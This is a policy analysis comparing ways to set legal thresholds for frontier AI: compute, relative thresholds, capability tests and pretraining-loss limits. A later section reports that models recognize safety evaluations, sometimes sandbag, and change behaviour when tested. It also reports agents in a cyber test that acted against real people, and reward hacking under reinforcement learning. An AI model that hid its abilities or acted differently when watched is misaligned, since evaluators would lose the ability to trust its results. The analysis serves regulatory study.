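Even an agency that could revise the threshold quickly would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) presents California's review as a response to efficiency gains, which could let developers train riskier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a reason to lower the threshold. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, presents the same review as a response to "scope creep," which is a reason to raise the threshold because growing investment and better chips will push more models over it.

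Both concerns are correct, but they call for opposite revisions. Officials would have to divide the threshold by three each year to keep it at the same level of capability if methods improve 3× a year. They would have to multiply it by four each year to keep it in proportion to the largest training runs if those runs keep growing at the rate seen before 2024. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the first policy and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 144 times higher, under the second.

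More technical evidence would not settle whether to lower or raise the threshold, because the two policies have different purposes. A regulator worried about a particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, needs to lower it, while one that wants to examine only the most advanced models, or has few staff, needs to raise it.

California's statute leans toward the second purpose, since it says the definition of "frontier model" should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." The EU's AI Act is mixed. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which would justify raising the threshold as those models improve. But the better algorithms mentioned in Article 51(3) also make smaller models more dangerous.

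The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models above its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and any others that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. The second clause would have lowered the effective threshold automatically as methods improved. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with a $100 million cost condition, which would have loosened the rule over time instead.

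Raising a threshold, which frees some companies from duties they already have, is probably easier politically than lowering it, which imposes duties on companies that had none and will object. An agency with the power to revise the threshold may therefore be most reluctant to use it when safety requires lowering the threshold.

### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A relative threshold covers models whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the factor is ten, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When somebody trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP without any new law.

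In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models fixed and relative thresholds would cover. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1× a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold step up in size received roughly ten times as much compute in total. They ran the forecast 1,000 times, varying uncertain quantities such as the growth rate and the largest run's share of training compute.

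The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within 10× of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

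The fixed thresholds count every model released so far, while the relative one counts only new models. We can compare them more fairly by subtracting each year's median total from the next year's. In 2028, about 48 new models would exceed 10²⁵ and 34 would exceed 10²⁶, while the relative threshold would cover 15. A narrower relative threshold, within about 3× of the largest run, would cover six to eight new models a year, and a wider one, within about 30×, would cover 20 to 24.

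A stable number of models helps a regulator plan its staffing. The forecast implies about 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, nearly one for each person in the EU's evaluation unit, though companies will not offer all of them in Europe.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the forecast range. However, they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the test. Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025 is better evidence, since it is consistent with the forecast for the end of that year. Kumar and Manning warn that their median forecasts are probably too low, because their database includes only notable models.

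The forecast for 10²⁶ could also be too high. At the chip prices quoted earlier, 40% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for more than fifty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet most of the models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Unless a few of its models were enormous, Anthropic seems to spend a much smaller share on final training runs than Kumar and Manning assumed. The Center for Data Innovation cites a similar projection from Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

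A relative threshold is harder to apply than a fixed one. Companies keep their training compute secret, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the current threshold. Kumar and Manning give the example of a threshold that stays fixed for three months at a time, which would at least let developers plan a short training run. A company could also raise the threshold for all models, including its own smaller ones, by training a single enormous model.

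A threshold tied to the largest training runs can also miss leading models. If David Sacks is right that the largest runs now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a rule covering everything within a factor of ten of them would have a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. This is California's current threshold, and it misses some of the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier.

### Do the leaders reach new dangers first?

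The main objection to a relative threshold is that a model doesn't become safer because somebody else has trained a larger one. Suppose the largest run, at 10²⁶ FLOP, produces the first model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The relative threshold is then 10²⁵. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year and the largest runs grow 4× a year, then a year later the same ability takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the threshold has risen to 4 × 10²⁵. Developers could train such a model while staying below the threshold after about eleven months, compared with about two years under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵.

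Supporters of relative thresholds can reply that each new danger will appear in the leading developers' models before it spreads. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make the fullest case for this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They describe two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect keeps the biggest spenders ahead, so they usually discover new capabilities first.

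A government that watches the leading developers therefore has some time to prepare before smaller ones catch up. For instance, it could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, or have the leading developers use their stronger models to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time."

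They also identify several exceptions. Specialized biology models may be dangerous even when trained with very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, was trained with only about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. If a leader publishes its model's parameters, or a thief steals them, others get the capability immediately. The leaders' advantage also shrinks in tasks where extra performance stops being useful. Even a long lead may not help with defense, because a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Developers also may not notice a dangerous capability unless they test for it thoroughly.

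The argument is also about the companies that spend the most, while a relative threshold compares single training runs. The biggest spenders used to usually be the companies with the largest runs. Anthropic is one of the biggest spenders, but its best models could be exempt under a threshold based on another company's largest run. The argument therefore supports watching the leading companies more than it supports using this particular threshold.

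When the leaders do reach a danger first, a relative threshold can reveal it, but the regulator then needs another rule for the smaller models that follow. In the example, the regulator has eleven months to put that rule in place. California's process, which takes about nineteen months from evidence to law, would be too slow.

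## Would tests of what a model can do draw a better line?

Compute thresholds need regular revision because they measure the compute used to train a model. A law could instead cover any model with a specified dangerous capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Such a rule would apply to the model whether its developer used 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP, so officials would not have to change it each time methods improved. It would also exempt very large models that are harmless.

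A capability threshold needs a smaller safety margin than a compute threshold. Most of the margin on compute comes from having to guess how fast methods will improve, but a finished model's test score already reflects the methods its developer used. Some margin is still necessary because users may later get more out of a model than its testers did, and nobody knows exactly which score is dangerous.

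### Risk, capability and compute

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ranks three kinds of threshold by how directly they relate to harm. The most direct is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Some older industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a model can increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

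Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough to depend on a limit based on risk. Capability is the next most closely tied to harm and is easier to measure than risk, while compute is the least closely tied.

Koessler and colleagues use each kind of threshold for a different purpose. Compute thresholds serve only as an initial filter, as they do for Heim and Koessler. Capability thresholds determine when a developer must add safety measures or pause, and risk thresholds help set the capability thresholds.

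To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, it looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an amateur succeeds in a biological attack, and expects ten amateurs a year to try. Each may then have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If their chance without AI is 1 in 100,000, a model may raise it at most tenfold. If twenty amateurs try, the limit falls to fivefold. So a capability threshold can go out of date too, when the number of attackers or the quality of defenses changes, even though better training methods don't affect it.

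In practice, companies have mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is, and Koessler and colleagues think this can make thresholds too strict. Companies also set these thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a change to the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a change may be sensible, but a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to change its own thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

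### From a threat scenario to a pass mark

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers test for dangerous abilities. A test for biological risk might go as follows.

Testers start with a scenario, such as a person with basic technical training who tries to make a dangerous virus. Biologists then identify what would stop that person. One obstacle might be laboratory work, because experiments often fail and a novice can't tell why. The testers write questions, some with images, about what went wrong in virology experiments, and give them to both the model and trained specialists for comparison.

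The testers then try to get the model's best performance. A released model normally refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal can look like inability. Developers therefore keep versions that refuse less, and may train them further on the subject. They also give the model tools and time to reason. The effort they should make depends on the attacker in the scenario, since a government has more resources than a lone amateur.

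Finally, somebody has to choose the cutoff score, which the Forum calls one of the hardest parts of the process. It suggests expert performance as a natural reference point. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert, the obstacle is probably still in place. Suppose experts answer 40% of the questions correctly. Testers might then investigate any model that scores above 30%, to allow for measurement error and better prompting later. The Forum gives no such numbers itself.

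If a model overcomes every obstacle the experts identified, the developer can add safeguards or run a more realistic trial. In the trial, novices attempt a harmless substitute for the dangerous work, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources. Suppose each group has forty people, and four succeed without the model and eight with it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, at 20% rather than 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a very large one.

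Even a bigger trial would not measure risk directly, because the organizers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker might lack. The Frontier Model Forum reports no consensus on how to convert such results into estimates of real-world risk. Developers run and score the same benchmarks (standardized tests) differently, so a law with a pass mark would also have to specify the test conditions.

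### One score from many tests

Individual benchmarks stop being useful once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare models released years apart. Epoch AI took the basic method from educational testing, where students often sit different exams.

The original version, by Ho and colleagues, uses this formula:

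score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the score is 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

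This makes it possible to compare two models that have not taken any of the same tests. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test and model B scores 50% on a hard one. A third model took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, so the hard test is three units more difficult. Model A is one unit above the easy test and model B is level with the hard one, which puts B two units ahead of A.

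The index does seem to measure something real. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for about 85% of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, in the length of tasks that models could complete.

Capability scores can also show differences that compute figures miss. On Epoch AI's scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, phi-4 scores 131 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 128. Meta used about fifty times as much compute for Llama as Microsoft did for phi-4, so a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover Llama and exempt phi-4, though they scored about the same. The error ranges, 122 to 133 for phi-4 and 115 to 131 for Llama, are too wide to tell which is more capable.

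Wide ranges would be awkward in a law. If the legal threshold were 150, GPT-5.1 would be covered with a score of 150.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 would be exempt with 149.9, even though the range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about 147 to 153. GPT-5.1's developer could cite that range to challenge the different treatment.

A general score can also hide the ability that matters. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude led in software engineering by 167 to 164. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compared their successors on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two models roughly tied on the general index, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade on the tasks was 17 points lower, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects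 of its employees.

A score in one field would be more useful for regulation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides several, including a cyber score that draws on security benchmarks outside the general index. A law about hacking should use a score like that, because a model could be unremarkable overall and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Any such score depends on choices that its makers may later change. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI has already replaced the index's statistical method. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reworking, gets different values partly because it drops eight benchmarks that people find easy and scores each reasoning setting of a model separately. It also questions whether one scale is enough. A law could freeze one version of an index, but the benchmarks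 in it would become too easy. If the law automatically adopted each new version, a private research group could change who the law covered.

### Adjusting compute for better methods

Lawmakers could also keep a compute threshold but apply it to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how much more efficient a developer's methods are than those of a reference year. If a model is trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP using methods nine times as efficient as those of 2024, its effective compute is 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ effective FLOP would cover it.

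Such a threshold could keep roughly the same meaning for years, but only if somebody could measure the multiplier. The estimates of progress range from 3× to 60× a year, so two years after the reference date the same training run could count as anywhere from 2.7 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁹ effective FLOP.

One official multiplier for the whole industry would overstate the efficiency of weaker developers and understate that of the leaders. Separate multipliers would require companies to reveal some of their most valuable secrets. The multiplier would also vary with the size of the training run and the older design used for comparison, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues showed. Even one model may not have a single correct multiplier, because a method that makes training in mathematics ten times as efficient may do little for biology.

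A regulator could use a model's test results to estimate how much compute a 2024 developer would have needed to get the same score. The early version of SB 1047 did something similar by covering models that performed as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. But a developer would then have to test a model to find out its effective compute, and the law might as well use the test score. Effective compute works better inside a company, where a rough estimate is enough because nobody has to defend it in court. The Forum reports that developers consider large efficiency gains, which they call compute multipliers, when they choose which training runs to examine.

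### Tests come late and miss things

A developer has to build at least part of a model before anyone can test it. A capability threshold therefore can't replace a compute ceiling if the goal is to prevent a dangerous model from ever existing. It can only make the developer stop partway or keep the finished model from the public.

How much this matters depends on the danger. Amateurs usually need access to a released model, so a test shortly before release may be early enough. But a model that acts on its own could do harm during training or testing, and a foreign government might steal one before its developer finishes it. Developers can test partly trained versions, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it is still difficult to infer the final model's abilities from them.

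Testing also takes time and money. Automated benchmarks take days, and tests of specific obstacles take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. Trials with novices need so many resources that the Forum doubts developers could run them for every model.

Hard tests are also expensive to create. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks requires 3,200 hours of paid work before any model is tested, and models may master the tasks soon afterward. In early 2026, Anthropic's tests for automated research became too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company resorted to asking 16 of its own researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague. They said no. Their answer may well have been right, but a company's survey of its own staff is a weak basis for a legal exemption.

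A low score may also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. People find better prompts and tools after a model's release, and an attacker can combine a model that plans well with another that carries plans out well. The Forum suggests leaving room for later improvements or treating test results as valid for a limited time. Either approach in effect restores part of the safety margin that a capability threshold was supposed to remove.

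Some tests are themselves dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity test, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they acted against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the end of September, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A law that made release conditional on such tests would have needed a rule for new models during the pause.

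### When a model recognizes a test

A test is most informative if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how this and other conditions that help people oversee AI are weakening. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model behaves. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reported that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

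Recognizing a test does not necessarily change how a model performs. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the description was correct.

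A small experiment on Anthropic's models fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also revealed what the test was about, so the drop may not come from test awareness alone. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

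Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses figures from the company's documentation for Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post reasonably criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior or whether the changes made it look safer.

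All these results concern behavior, but a capability threshold depends on ability. The corresponding worry is that a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026) summarized AISI's findings that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence they did so spontaneously. This is reassuring about the models of 2025 but less so about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's August risk report lists hidden capabilities and undetected test awareness among the limits of its analysis.

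A high score is therefore better evidence for a regulator than a low one. Solving a hard problem shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may not have used it. Training the model further on the task before testing helps to tell these apart. Compute can help too. If a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP scores like one trained with 10²⁴, testers should suspect the test before they conclude that the model is safe.

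### Who has to take the test?

If a law covers every model with a dangerous ability, every developer, even a startup, has to check whether its models have one. That burden is the main practical objection to using capability alone, and it is the reason Transformer gave for keeping compute thresholds.

The usual reply is to use both in sequence. Compute determines who must test, and the results determine what the developer must do next. Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach, and the EU's AI Act already includes the first step. Some companies do the same internally. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may let models below a certain number of FLOP skip the tests for dangerous abilities, unless the model specializes in an area such as biological sequences.

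Cheap tests can help decide which models above the compute threshold need the expensive tests. In the earlier example, compute selected 30 of 1,000 models for tests costing $200,000 each, or $6 million. Suppose lawmakers lower the threshold to select 200 models, each of which takes automated benchmarks costing $5,000. If 170 score far below the danger level and the other 30 go on to the full tests, the total is $7 million. For the extra $1 million, the regulator can check nearly seven times as many models, and most small developers above the threshold pay only $5,000.

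Either stage can still miss dangerous models. If the compute threshold selects 90% of them and the tests identify 80% of those, the rule catches 72%. The American threshold would miss some of Anthropic's leading models. But because the full tests come later, the compute threshold can be low without imposing the full burden on everyone above it.

Regulators could also test some exempt models themselves, at public expense. They would do better to start with models that score surprisingly well on public benchmarks for their size than to choose at random. If ten of 970 exempt models were dangerous and officials tested ten at random, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one. Epoch AI's index could help identify the high scorers, but *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges that the index covers smaller models less completely, because Epoch AI prioritizes testing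 the leading ones.

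## Would pretraining loss work as a single limit?

Pretraining loss is much easier to measure than dangerous capabilities and, unlike compute, it improves when developers find better methods. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use it to help set shared limits on development. He did not propose using loss alone, but the debate since then has mostly been about how much we can learn from it.

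### A worked example

A pretrained language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure its loss, testers run it on text it has not seen in training and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

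Suppose the test text has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Its loss is:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15

A better model might give the same tokens 60%, 40%, 90% and 20%, for a loss of 0.79. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The first model's perplexity is e¹·¹⁵, or about 3.2, so its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. The better model's perplexity is 2.2. OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

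OpenAI measures loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. That drop means the probability a model typically gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

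### What Pachocki proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a huge amount of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression because a computer can store likely tokens in fewer bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 25% takes two. GPT-3.5's loss is about 1.4 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 is about 1.1 bits per token.

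In the central paragraph of his proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects it to become harder to check whether models behave as intended. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Before crossing a limit, they would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would then agree on the next limit.

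In the terms used for compute, each limit would be a voluntary ceiling that lifts when safety research catches up. The ceiling would need a margin to cover the wait, and nobody can say how long that would be.

Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: loss is hard to compare between companies, it is not tied to tests that a developer could act on, it does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

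The same fall in loss can reflect very different gains in ability, depending on the lowest possible loss, which is unknown. That minimum is above zero because some of what people write is impossible to predict. If it is 0.60 on OpenAI's test, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 15%.

It is also hard to tell from a model's loss which abilities it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator would therefore face the same uncertainty about where danger begins whether the limit was on loss or on compute.

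### Better methods lower the loss

Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Under the scaling law used earlier, methods three times as efficient lower the loss by about 5% with no extra compute, for example from 0.80 to 0.76. A compute threshold can't distinguish between these two models because they use the same compute, but a loss limit of 0.78 would allow the first and prohibit the second.

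A limit on loss would apply equally to a company that reached a loss of 0.76 with 10²⁶ FLOP and one that later reached it with 10²⁴. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considered perplexity a much better guide than compute because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Loss also takes little compute to measure. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters over ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than two hours on a single A100 at top speed. Developers can repeat the measurement throughout training and stop when they reach the limit, whereas many tests for dangerous abilities need a finished model. Loss can also be measured on ordinary text, which doesn't look like a test, so a model is less likely to detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.

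But a developer can't know the exact loss before training begins. Scaling laws predict it well for familiar methods but less well for new ones, which are the ones that make a compute threshold outdated. A rule that applies from the first day of training would still need a measure like compute.

### The sudden fall in 2026

Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

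Thirteen models from one company, measured on one collection of code, are weak evidence for a lasting change in speed. METR says more data would help with interpretation, and it left an unreleased OpenAI model out of its fit. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also acknowledges that its test text is fairly short, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

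The sharp fall could also be delayed progress arriving all at once. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. Delayed progress seems at least as likely as a permanent sevenfold acceleration, though either would bring the next limit closer.

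Broad measures of capability did not show the same break. On December 5, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

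Whatever the reason, a large change in loss did not bring an equally unusual change in measured capability. Between 2023 and 2025, measured capability rose without a large change in loss. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, but Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a capability score of 126 and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.

### What the loss leaves out

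Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4, 2026, and published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an "excellent research tool" but gave three reasons against basing a limit on it: it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

His main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses and the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The last column adds the scores from Epoch AI.

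| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

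Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage.

This is strong evidence against using loss alone, and the choice of index matters little, since Epoch AI's scores put the four OpenAI models in the same order. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's actual proposal, because he included other measurements and had already conceded the point about advances outside pretraining.

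### How much would a limit on loss slow AI down?

Estimating how much progress would still be possible under a limit takes more than a few pairs of models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this from 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, then fitted a line that predicts a reasoning model's capability score on Epoch AI's scale from that loss and the reasoning model's release date.

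At the same pretraining loss, models gained 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as overall progress (interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carries over, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov is not sure the finding carries over to the leading companies' private models. Developers of open models can also train on the leading companies' outputs, which may have made their later models better at the same loss. Under a limit, companies would move money and researchers from pretraining to work the limit didn't cover, so models would probably improve faster at a fixed loss.

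These figures also give a rough idea of the safety margin that a limit on loss would need. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 would be dangerous with today's post-training. At Ivanov's rate, better post-training would add about 21 points to a model with any given loss in three years, so a model with a loss somewhat above 0.70 could then be equally dangerous.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5, neither of which had the reasoning training of o1 and o3, gives a rough estimate of how much higher the limit would have to be. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and its score was about 8 to 10 points higher. At that rate, a 21-point difference in score corresponds to a difference of 0.06 to 0.07 in loss, so a limit meant to last three years would have to be about 0.76 or 0.77. OpenAI has already reached 0.76. If the companies revised the limit every six months, it could be about 0.71.

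One pair of models is a weak basis for this calculation. The margin may well have to be wider, because in 2026 loss fell sharply without an equally sharp rise in capability scores. If a capability point now corresponds to a larger change in loss, a 21-point difference corresponds to a loss difference of more than 0.07. A limit on loss therefore also needs a substantial margin, even though it removes the need to guess how fast pretraining will improve.

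### More reinforcement learning

If companies can't improve pretraining, they have a strong reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns in a post that this "may be a more dangerous path," according to The Rupture Brief. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever output gets a high score, which can include cheating that the grader fails to notice.

How serious this is depends on how much further reinforcement learning can improve the same pretrained model. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 shows that the gain can be large, but the next one might be smaller. We also don't know how much more reinforcement learning a limit would lead companies to do. Kaplan's warning is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

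Companies could also use the waiting time to find better pretraining methods, a problem Lorica notes in Anthropic's response. Once the milestone was reached, they could apply several years of discoveries in one training run and pass the next limit quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post and argues for restricting AI research itself, preferably by capping the compute companies can use for it.

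A limit on loss could still be useful. Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months, and concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development. The limit's failure to account for reinforcement learning matters much less over a few months than over three years.

### Making the number look worse

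A limit on loss would give companies a reason to make their models look bad at predicting text, which is easy to do. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it can still be extremely capable.

Subtler changes would be harder to spot. Suppose a model gives one token in every hundred a hundredth of the probability it should. Each of those tokens adds 4.6 to the total loss, so the average rises by 0.046. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of about 0.74, well outside the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities.

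A company could get around the limit without sabotaging its model. According to oaoage, Kaplan points out that the way a company organizes training, or the format of the test, can change the measured loss. A company could also stop the official pretraining just before the limit and train the model on more text in a later stage, so a rule would have to define exactly when pretraining ends.

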